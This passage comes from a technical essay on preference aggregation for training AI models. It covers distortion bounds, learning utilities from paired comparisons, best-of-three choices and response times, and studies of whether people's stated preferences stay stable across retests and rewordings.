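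The gap grows when training also limits how far the model can drift from its starting point. Nash learning still guarantees $K$, measured against the best policy within the same limit, but the distortion of standard reward learning can grow exponentially with $\beta$. For example, take $\beta = 10$ and three responses. Nearly everyone has utility 0.1 for the first, 0 for the second and 1 for the third, while 0.03% of people have utility 1 for the second and 0 for the others. Suppose annotators almost always compare one of the first two responses with the third, and almost never compare the first two with each other. The second response then wins slightly more often than the first, because of the 0.03% who prefer it, and gets the higher reward. If the starting model hardly ever writes the third response and can't drift far enough to change that, training pushes it towards the second, even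 though the first has over 300 times the second's average utility.

These are worst cases, and nothing in the theory shows that real populations come close to them. The ratio also depends on where zero is. Adding 1 to every utility in the example with the special response would change nobody's choices, but it would lower the ratio from 2.5 to 1.1. The shared $\beta$ matters even more, because it makes how consistently annotators choose the common unit of utility. If two annotators care equally but one chooses more carefully, the theory treats the careful one as caring more.

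More comparisons per person could remove the lower bound, but only for an unusual kind of rule. Gölz and colleagues adjust the example so that the special response loses narrowly to every other response. They show that the bound still holds, however many comparisons each person makes, for any rule that gives such a response no more than an equal share of the probability. Borda scores and Nash learning both meet this condition. A developer who wants the highest average utility must therefore sometimes choose a response that loses every pairwise contest, and needs good evidence of how strongly people feel to justify that choice.

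### Asking each person twice

A developer who prefers an egalitarian ordering to the sum has to know how utilities are spread across people, not just their average.

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, study what a few questions per person can reveal about that person's utility. In their model, a person's utility is a weighted sum of a response's features, and people always pick the response they prefer. The squares of each person's weights sum to 1. The developer can create pairs of responses that differ in any combination of features.

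Under these assumptions, one comparison per person is enough to maximise average utility. With two features, say detail and warnings, each person's weights are a direction on a compass. A question is also a direction, given by how the first response differs from the second, and a person picks the first response if the two directions are less than 90 degrees apart. Averaging the directions of all possible questions, counting zero whenever the person picks the second response, gives a vector that points along the person's weights and has length $1/\pi$, whoever the person is. If many people each answer one random question, the same average over their answers therefore gives $1/\pi$ times the population's average weights, which determine the utilitarian ranking.

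This doesn't contradict the lower bound on distortion, because Ge and colleagues assume more. Their questions can compare responses that differ in every direction, whereas the rules in the distortion theorem use only pairs from a fixed list of responses. They also assume that everyone cares equally overall. If one person's weight vector were ten times as long as another's, both might give the same answers, so people count equally only because their vectors are assumed to have equal length. Relative utilitarians similarly rescale everyone's utilities to the same range.

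Even with these assumptions, one comparison per person doesn't reveal the spread of utilities. Suppose half of one population wants more detail and half wants less, and nobody cares about warnings. In another population, half want more warnings and half want fewer, and nobody cares about detail. Every comparison splits both populations evenly if indifferent people toss a coin. But a very detailed response would please half of the first population and displease the other half, while making no difference to the second population.

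A developer can tell the two populations apart by asking each person two questions. The first offers a response with more detail and more warnings, and the second offers one with more detail and fewer warnings. Everyone in the first population gives the same answer to both questions, while everyone in the second accepts one offer and rejects the other. The developer needs to know which answers came from the same person, but not who that person is.

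Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per person identify the entire distribution of weights. One comparison per person already determines the averages of all odd-degree products of weights, such as the average weight. An even-degree product, such as a squared weight, is a product of two odd-degree ones, so its average can be worked out from two answers by the same person. Measuring finer details of the distribution this way takes many more people. Halpern and colleagues describe how two comparisons are also enough, under mild structural conditions, when people choose with Bradley-Terry noise.

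A single graded question can replace the two comparisons. It asks whether someone prefers one response to the other by more than a set threshold, and for almost every threshold, the answers identify the whole distribution. Many datasets already record strong and weak preferences, but they can be used this way only if "strongly prefer" means the same difference in utility to everyone.

The hardest assumption to meet may be that pairs of responses can differ in any combination of features. A language model can't easily write two responses that differ in caution but not in length or tone. If caution and length always change together, asking more questions won't distinguish people who dislike caution from people who dislike long answers.

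Egalitarian orderings also need utility levels, but choices reveal only differences in utility. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) concludes more generally that if the best policy must be the same for every set of individual rewards that fits the choices, a developer can only combine those rewards as a weighted sum, plus a constant. Ge and colleagues avoid the problem by leaving personal constants out of their model, which fixes the zero point of each person's utility scale by assumption.

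### Choosing the best of three

Another way to learn more from each person is to show them three responses and ask which is best. In *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) assume that people's utilities for a list of responses follow a joint normal distribution, with any averages and any correlations between responses. They prove that with three or more responses, infinitely many such distributions fit the same pairwise win rates.

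For example, suppose that A, B and D all have the same average utility and the same variance. People then split evenly between any two of them, whatever the correlations. If people's utilities for the three are independent, each response is best for a third of people. But if D is a near-copy of B, so that whoever likes one likes the other, A is best for about half of people and B and D for about a quarter each.

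Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that best-of-three choices identify the averages and correlations for any number of responses, apart from a common scale and whatever each person adds equally to all their utilities. One step of the proof recovers full rankings of three responses:

$$P(x \succ y \succ z) = P(y \succ z) - P(y \text{ is the best of the three}).$$

This holds because anyone who prefers $y$ to $z$ either likes $y$ best or ranks $x$ above it.

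Cherapanamjeri and colleagues tested the method by predicting a person's choice between two items from that person's ranking of four others. On simulated data with equal average utilities and strong correlations, a model trained on pairs did no better than chance, while one trained on best-of-three choices was right 79% of the time. On a dataset where everyone ranked the same ten or so kinds of sushi, the model trained on pairs was right 65% of the time and the one trained on best-of-three choices 68%. On film and joke ratings, training on best-of-three choices again beat training on pairs, but the resulting model was rarely better than a standard model without correlations. They explain that differences in average popularity dominate these datasets. People may disagree more about how an AI model should behave than about which films are good, but the experiments don't test this.

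The normal distribution is a troubling assumption for a developer who has to choose one default. It is symmetric, so if most people prefer $x$ to $y$, $x$ also has the higher average utility. This rules out the second town, where a majority mildly prefers B and a minority strongly prefers C. Correlations are more useful to a developer who can offer several models or responses, because adding a second option that appeals to the same people as the first adds little.

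### Timing the choice

People usually decide faster when they have a strong preference. The *drift-diffusion model*, a standard model of choice in psychology, describes a decision as evidence that accumulates over time with random fluctuations. The evidence drifts at a rate $v$, the difference in utility between the two options, and the person decides when it reaches $b$ or $-b$. The boundary $b$ measures caution. The chance of choosing the first option is $\sigma(2bv)$, the Bradley-Terry formula again, and the average decision time is

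$$\frac{b}{v}\tanh(bv).$$

With $b = 0.5$, this model gives the same choices as in the two towns. On average, the people in the second town with a lead of 5.5 for C take 36% as long to decide as an indifferent person. Their neighbours take 91% as long, and people in the first town take 99% as long. So although the towns have the same win rates, the second has a group who pick C very quickly.

*A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) estimates a single person's preferences from the ratio of their average choice to their average response time. If we count a choice of C as 1 and a choice of B as −1, this ratio is $v/b$ in the drift-diffusion model. This method fails for pooled data. In the second town, the average choice is about −0.2, so the ratio is negative and wrongly favours B.

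Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) solve this problem in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* by weighting each choice according to how long it took. They derive a weight $w_b(t)$ such that, for someone with drift $v$, the choice multiplied by the weight equals $v$ on average. Since this holds for each person, averaging over anonymous people gives the average difference in utility, even if each of them makes only one choice. One can estimate the boundary from the fastest responses in the same data. If utilities are weighted sums of features, the distortion falls to 1.

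The method depends heavily on everyone having the same boundary. An indifferent person takes $b^2$ on average to decide, so an indifferent person with half the boundary takes a quarter as long, which is even faster than the people with a lead of 5.5. Echenique and colleagues show that if boundaries differ, their method estimates the lowest one in the population. They suggest estimating a separate boundary for each observable group, such as people using the same interface, but that doesn't address differences within a group.

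Reading time causes a similar problem. The method can correct for a delay that is the same for everyone, but not yet for one that varies randomly. Annotators comparing two long answers about medication read at different speeds and get distracted, so their delays vary.

The evidence from real choices is also limited. Echenique and colleagues used 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller reward today and a larger one later. On a measure where 1 means that the estimated preferences point in exactly the right direction, their method scored about 0.998, a slight improvement on choices alone, which already scored 0.993 to 0.994. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, tested a related method on preferences between images and found that response times make reward learning more efficient. In their theory, the error from choices alone can grow exponentially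 with the size of the rewards, because people choose a much better option almost every time, so their choices no longer reveal how much better it is. Neither experiment used responses from a language model, and standard preference datasets don't yet record response times.

### Which data for which ordering

A method that compares the intensity of preferences across people has to make their utilities comparable by assuming a common unit. Gölz and colleagues assume that everyone is equally consistent, Ge and colleagues that everyone's weights have equal length, and Echenique and colleagues that everyone is equally cautious. A developer should choose one of these assumptions deliberately and check it.

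The orderings also differ in what they need.

| Ordering | What the developer has to know | Data that could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Larger sum is better | Average differences in utility, in a common unit | Many answers from each person, response times or calibrated ratings |
| Average minus a penalty for spread | How utilities are distributed, with a common zero | At least two linked answers per person, plus ratings to fix the zero |
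| Larger minimum, or leximin | Utility levels, including those of rare groups | Calibrated ratings, and a deliberate search for the people most affected |

The easiest improvement is to keep an anonymous identifier for each annotator, because a developer can't use repeated answers without one. Some datasets, such as Community Alignment, already link each person's comparisons.

Another option is to change the questions. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) shows that anonymous forced choices can't separate lasting disagreement from cases where people had no clear preference but had to pick something, since either can produce a 50% win rate. Asking the same person again reveals lasting disagreement, and letting people abstain reveals when they have no clear preference. A developer needs both methods to measure the two fully.

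With enough independent answers from one person, a developer could use the Bradley-Terry formula to recover that person's utilities up to a constant. But strong preferences take many answers to measure. Someone whose utility is 3 higher for one response than for the other picks the lower-utility response about 5 times in 100. If the difference is 5.5, they pick it less than once in 200. People also remember what they said, so asking the same question 100 times wouldn't produce 100 independent answers. A developer would have to vary the wording or the prompt, and assume that the preference stays the same.

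Doing all this with every annotator would be too expensive. A developer could instead recruit a few hundred people for a detailed study, collect repeated choices, response times and calibrated ratings from each, and estimate average utilities separately from each kind of data. If the same response comes first in all three sets of estimates, the developer has reason to trust the ranking. If the estimates differ for a response that a minority seems to want badly, the developer can ask those people what they would give up to get it.

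## Do people have stable utilities over model behaviour?

The methods for recovering utilities from choices assume that each person has utilities to recover. So does the welfarism theorem, which takes one utility function per stakeholder as given and doesn't ask where it came from. If people's answers simply reported such a function, they would have four properties:

- People would give the same answer when asked the same question again.
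- Anyone who preferred A to B and B to C would also prefer A to C.
- Faced with any two responses, people would prefer one or find them equally good, and would never be unable to compare them.
- Answers would depend on the responses and what they lead to, not on the wording or order of the questions.

Nobody expects people to meet this standard perfectly, but it matters to a developer how far they fall short and whether they do so at random.

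### Asking the same question again

The most thorough repeat-question studies concern kidney transplants. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues asked people which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney. In the larger of their two studies, participants judged 60 pairs of patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared twice in every session, with the patients and their features in a new order each time. The researchers recruited 82 people and analysed the answers of the 52 who gave at least 300.

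When nearly everyone agreed about a pair, individuals were also consistent, choosing the same patient about 99% of the time. On the three controversial pairs, they gave their own more common answer only 86% to 88% of the time, and even someone tossing a coin would score at least 50% on this measure. Only 5 of the 52 people never changed an answer to a repeated pair. The averages and spreads for the controversial pairs imply that two answers from the same person to the same pair differed about 20% of the time.

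People changed their answers mostly when the choice was close. Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each person gave to each feature and used the weights to score the patients. Answers were less stable when the two patients' scores were closer (a rank correlation of 0.54 for the controversial pairs). People also took longer when they gave their less common answer, so haste probably doesn't explain the changes.

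Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the design with 404 people who completed three to five sessions. On average, participants gave their less common answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. They also fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session. A person's models agreed slightly less when the sessions were further apart, which suggests that some people's priorities drifted.

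Over time, people with stable answers came to rely more on whichever feature they cared about most, while others kept changing how much weight they gave each feature. When a model was trained on some of a person's choices and used to predict the rest, its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable group. Relying more on one feature could mean that people had worked out what they thought, or that they were tired and had started to ignore the other features. Keswani and colleagues conclude that it's impossible to tell which from choices alone.

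Choosing between two patients described by a few numbers is quite unlike comparing two chatbot answers, for which there is much less evidence. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (October 2026), participants compared responses to queries from their own ChatGPT histories. Only one response in each pair drew on personal information about the participant. Ten participants returned three days later and judged 75 of the same pairs again, without seeing their earlier choices.

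| First judgement | Preferred the same response again | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

The rate for slight preferences is further above chance than it looks, because chance here is below 50%. A second answer of "about the same" counts as a failure to agree, and 18% of judgements in the main dataset were ties. Someone who gave random second answers with that share of ties would match their first answer 41% of the time.

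Ten people are too few to settle the question, since one or two careless participants could change every number in the table. Even if we treat the 75 comparisons as independent, the 15-point gap between strong and slight preferences has a margin of error of about 22 points, so there may be no real difference. A difference is still plausible, because people in the kidney studies were also steadier when the options were further apart.

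The researchers tested their model on only the "much better" judgements, which made up 291 of the 673 strict preferences. This is a sensible way to get cleaner test data, but a social ranking built only from such judgements would ignore slight preferences, however many people shared them.

Over longer periods, people's ratings may change because they learn. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), one annotator rated some AI-generated images again after six months. The two sets of ratings agreed moderately, with a weighted kappa of 0.54, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers think the annotator had become more sensitive to errors in how the images represented a community. If so, the later ratings were better, and averaging them with the earlier ones would be a mistake.

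### Does the wording change the answer?

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports 683 cases in the PRISM dataset where the same person rated two nearly identical exchanges with a chatbot. In 20% of these cases, the scores differed by at least 15 points on the 100-point scale. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100.

That example is one of 44 cases in which the two exchanges were identical but the scores differed by 35 points on average. Ghafouri and colleagues selected these cases because the scores differed by at least 15 points, so they don't show how common such large differences are.

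Ghafouri and colleagues studied how wording affects ratings using PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were. For three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, a person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, but 0 to a request for a plan to increase the reactor's output by manipulating boron levels and suppressing automatic shutdown.

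Nobody in this dataset rated an identical prompt twice, so we don't know how much of the difference in ratings came from the wording and how much would have appeared anyway. The person who gave 100 and 0 may also have thought that the second request was about running a reactor efficiently. That would be a mistake about the facts, and their dislike of nuclear accidents could still be stable.

The inconsistency may not average out. Ghafouri and colleagues found that more consistent raters scored prompts as about 13 points more harmful. Removing the least consistent raters changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The scale could explain part of this link between consistency and harm ratings, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. A developer who removes inconsistent raters may therefore be removing lenient ones.

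The wording of the question affects people's answers, as does the wording of the options. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes an experiment that changed only the question people answered when comparing examples of an AI agent's behaviour. One version encouraged them to judge by the reward the agent had collected, and another by how far its behaviour fell short of the best possible. Each version moved answers towards the intended standard. This shows that "which is better?" leaves people to choose a standard for themselves. Their preferences may still be stable, since they could have had settled views on both questions.

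The order of responses seems to be less of a problem, at least in one study. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) found no tendency to favour the first or second response. Annotators who went back and forth between the responses at least twice were more likely to disagree with other annotators, which suggests these choices were hard.

### Cycles in one person's choices

To test whether someone's choices are transitive, we need that person to compare every pair from the same set of three responses. If different people supply the comparisons, a cycle may only show that they disagree. Papers on training methods often say that human feedback is intransitive, as *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) does, without giving a rate for individuals. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) attributes cycles in preference data to near ties, tasks with several defensible answers, and conflicts between groups of annotators.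 In the last case, every annotator could be consistent. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) does report a rate, but for language models acting as judges. A small Llama 3 model's preferences were intransitive 10.8% of the time.

A cycle rate for individual people would still be hard to interpret, because noisy choices can form cycles even when utilities are fixed. Suppose someone's utilities for A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, and their choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula. They choose A over B 73.1% of the time, B over C equally often, and A over C 88.1% of the time. The chance that they choose A over B, B over C and C over A is 0.731 × 0.731 × 0.119, or 6.4%. The chance of the opposite cycle is 0.269 × 0.269 × 0.881, also 6.4%. So this person's choices form a cycle almost 13% of the time.

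The two cycles are equally likely whatever the utilities, because

$$\frac{P(A \succ B)\,P(B \succ C)\,P(C \succ A)}{P(B \succ A)\,P(C \succ B)\,P(A \succ C)} = e^{(u_A-u_B)+(u_B-u_C)+(u_C-u_A)} = 1.$$

Comparing the directions of cycles is a better test than counting them. If someone repeats the three comparisons many times and cycles in one direction much more often than the other, Bradley-Terry noise around a fixed utility function can't explain the difference.

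### What does a tie mean?

A person who says that two responses are about the same may find them equally good, may not have noticed a difference, or may be unable to compare them. The theorem's framework allows for people who find two responses equally good, but not for people who can't compare them.

Some evidence fits the simplest reading of a tie, that the two models are equally good. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) analysed data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models. Ties were more common between closely matched models, with a median rate of 21.1% for the closest pairs. The paper also shows that the estimated gap between two models depends on whether we drop ties or count them as half a vote for each side. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) questions the simplest reading. Widening the range of ratings treated as a tie improved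 its predictions of ties but worsened its predictions of wins and losses.

Slightly improving one option can help show whether someone is indifferent between two responses, judges them only roughly, or can't compare them. Suppose someone says a refusal and full instructions for opening the lock are equally good. If we make the instructions slightly clearer, a person who was exactly indifferent should prefer them. Someone who judges only roughly may need a bigger improvement. If even a large improvement doesn't produce a preference, the person probably can't compare the benefit to the user with the risk to the bystander.

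Recording such an answer as a tie would, by transitivity, make the two versions of the instructions tie too. Treating a planner's unranked pairs as ties causes the same problem.

### What the large projects asked

Three of the largest attempts to find out what people want from AI models used different designs. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) describes how Meta collected the Community Alignment dataset. Its 3,603 paid annotators picked the best of four responses, both to prompts the researchers supplied and to their own. The median annotator completed 26 conversations. Annotators also explained their choice in 44% of the comparisons.

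PRISM participants first said in a survey how much they cared about qualities such as factuality and creativity. They then wrote their own prompts and rated up to four models' responses on the slider. In OpenAI's 2025 survey on its Model Spec, the company's written rules for its models, each participant ranked four responses to each of 5 to 20 prompts that OpenAI had selected, and gave reasons.

None of these formats lets a person report a cycle about one set of responses. Rankings and slider scores are transitive by design, and picking the best of four gives three comparisons, all won by the same response. The formats have practical advantages, but their data can't be evidence that people's underlying preferences are transitive.

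Ordinary quality checks do not establish stability either. Zhang and colleagues used training, attention tests and audits of annotators' explanations, but an attentive annotator with a good explanation could still choose differently a week later.

In PRISM, the values people stated in the survey correlated only weakly with how they later rated and explained their preferred responses. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* suggests that the conversation, the models or the design of the task might explain this. A person can also care about creativity in general but not want it in an answer about taxes. The weak correlation therefore doesn't prove that people's utilities are unstable, but it makes it risky to infer their utilities for responses from the general values they state.

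The choice of candidate responses creates another difficulty. In a separate survey, Zhang and colleagues found that 15,000 people in five countries differed widely in the values they wanted responses to reflect. The default answers of 21 language models were much more alike. Averaged across models, only 15% of sets of four sampled responses included one that expressed traditional values. The figure rose to 60% when the researchers asked a model for four responses with diverse values. They used this approach for Community Alignment.

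More varied candidate responses might also make people's answers more stable. Choosing between four nearly identical responses is a close call, and in the kidney studies, most changes of mind were on close calls. Low agreement on a retest could therefore result from options that are too similar as much as from a lack of firm preferences.

### Raters, stakeholders and outcomes

The people who rate a response are often not the people it affects. PRISM participants at least rated answers to their own questions. But if a participant had asked how to open a lock, the study would not have asked other people with the same lock to rate the answer.

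PRISM also provides evidence that the choice of raters matters. Its researchers repeatedly drew groups of 100 people, selected the model each group rated highest on average, and checked how other participants had rated that model. When only men chose, people who weren't men tended to rate the selected model lower, or were less likely to have it as their favourite, than when a representative group chose. The data don't cover effects on people outside the conversations.

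Even when raters are stakeholders, they see a text and have to guess what will follow from it. Suppose a person's utility for an outcome $o$ is $u(o)$, and they think response $x$ leads to it with probability $p(o \mid x)$. Their utility for the response is then

$$v(x) = \sum_o p(o \mid x)\,u(o).$$

Suppose the bystander assigns a utility of 0 to a refusal, 2 to the user getting home safely with full instructions, and −100 to a burglary. If she thinks full instructions carry a 1% risk of a burglary, their expected utility is 0.99 × 2 − 0.01 × 100, or about 1, and she prefers them to a refusal. If she then reads the news and raises her estimate to 3%, their expected utility falls to about −1, and she prefers the refusal. Her answer would change on a retest, although her utilities for the outcomes stayed the same.

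The developer also can't learn from her answer which risk estimate is right. Someone with better information about burglaries could use her utilities for outcomes and ignore her guess about the risk, but her choice between responses depends on both. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* raises a similar concern about people who want human-like chatbots despite evidence of harm.

The gap grows when a response stands for a whole policy. Participants in OpenAI's survey judged each behaviour in isolation, and OpenAI didn't check its final proposals with them. OpenAI acknowledges that someone could approve of erotica without considering children's safety or emotional reliance on the model, or judge single prompts without considering large-scale political persuasion. One persuasive political message may do little harm, while a million personalised ones could affect an election, so a person can sensibly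 like each message and oppose the policy.

Wojtowicz and colleagues measure impact over the prompts that a model will face in deployment, but they still rely on people's utilities for single responses and assume that these utilities are fixed apart from Bradley-Terry noise.

### Noise, or preferences formed in answering?

Unstable answers have two main explanations. One is that people have fixed utilities but report them with random errors. The other is that people often have no preference until someone asks, and then form one from whatever considerations come to mind.

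On the noise view, retests could measure strength of preference. If someone chooses a response with probability $p$ each time, two independent answers agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. Ignoring ties, the 73.9% agreement for strong preferences in the three-day retest gives $p = 0.85$, which is a utility difference of about 1.7 in the Bradley-Terry model. The 58.6% agreement for slight preferences gives a difference of about 0.9. These figures are only illustrative, since the retest had ten people.

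*On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes response noise from two kinds of change in a person's priorities. Priorities might vary randomly from one question to the next, or they might change for a while and then settle. The researchers used simulations to test methods that choose the next question based on earlier answers. The better of two such methods handled ordinary response noise well and outperformed random questioning. It lost this advantage when priorities varied a lot, or when they changed drastically and involved many features, because it relied on answers that no longer represented the person.

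Ghafouri and colleagues defend a version of the second view. They distinguish constructed preferences, which people assemble on the spot from real considerations, from "non-attitudes", where no preference exists. For example, a neutral answer about whether a celebrity is a good role model can seem balanced one day and evasive the next, while a rating of "Hi there!" may reflect only the need to move the slider. They accept that someone who chooses A in 75% of contexts may have a weak preference for A, but they object to treating every inconsistent answer as a weak preference.

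Existing data don't separate the two views well. Close calls should produce more changes on both, since small errors and passing considerations are each more likely to tip a close decision. A controlled experiment could do better. We could randomly assign several hundred people to three groups:

1. The first group reads a reminder of how unpleasant it is to be locked out, and then compares responses to the lock question.
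2. The second group reads a reminder of how unpleasant it is to be burgled, and then makes the same comparisons.
3. The third group makes no comparisons yet.

We would ask the first two groups each question several times, sometimes in identical words and sometimes reworded without changing its meaning. A month later, all three groups would answer neutrally worded versions. The reminders should contain no new information, and participants should estimate the risk of a burglary each time, so we can tell whether their beliefs have changed.

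If people have fixed utilities and make random errors, the reminders should have no effect, and rewording a question should change answers no more often than repeating it exactly. If people form preferences afresh each time, the first two groups should differ at first and become similar after a month. If people form a preference when they first answer and then keep it, the groups should still differ after a month. Each person could then have an excellent retest score even though a reminder had determined their preference, so high retest agreement can't show on its own that a preference existed before the question.

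### Which conditions survive?

If instability is only noise, all the theorem's conditions still make sense for the underlying utilities, but the developer has to estimate them. Two responses with equal utilities may get different estimates by chance, and a rule applied to the estimates will then rank one above the other. More answers from each person reduce these errors if the developer has the right model of the noise.

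If people form their preferences as they answer questions, each way of asking may produce a different profile of utilities. The theorem still applies to any rule that handles all these profiles, as long as each person's answers to a given set of questions fit a utility function. Pareto indifference, independence and the ordering requirement can all hold, yet the same people can get a different social ranking because someone reworded a question.

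Independence also loses much of its practical value, which was to let a developer compare answering with a warning and answering in full without deciding which other responses to consider. Suppose people rate the answer with a warning highly when they see it beside a refusal, and poorly otherwise. The social ranking of the two answers then depends on whether the survey included the refusal. The rule still satisfies independence, because people's utilities for the two answers have changed.

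Unstable utilities would be a bigger problem for Samuelson's single-profile approach, which bases the ranking on people's actual preferences and so needs one actual profile. If different fair ways of asking produce different profiles, the developer has to choose between them or combine them. The many profiles in the welfarism theorem would become more plausible, since even one population can produce several.

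A cautious developer could count only preferences that persist under every reasonable way of asking. Weak Pareto then holds in a limited form, in which one response ranks above another if everyone prefers it however we ask. Pareto indifference also holds in a limited form, in which two responses rank equally if everyone finds them equally good however we ask. But many people will have no robust preference between many pairs of responses. They then have no single utility function to which the theorem could apply, and this approach won't always produce a complete social ranking.

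All of this concerns utilities that measure preference. If they measure well-being instead, a person can have definite utilities even if their answers are unstable. Someone who wavers between two explanations of how to take a medicine may be much safer with one of them. The utilities in the theorem can reflect that difference, but the person's ratings don't reveal it, so the developer will have to learn it from what happens to patients.
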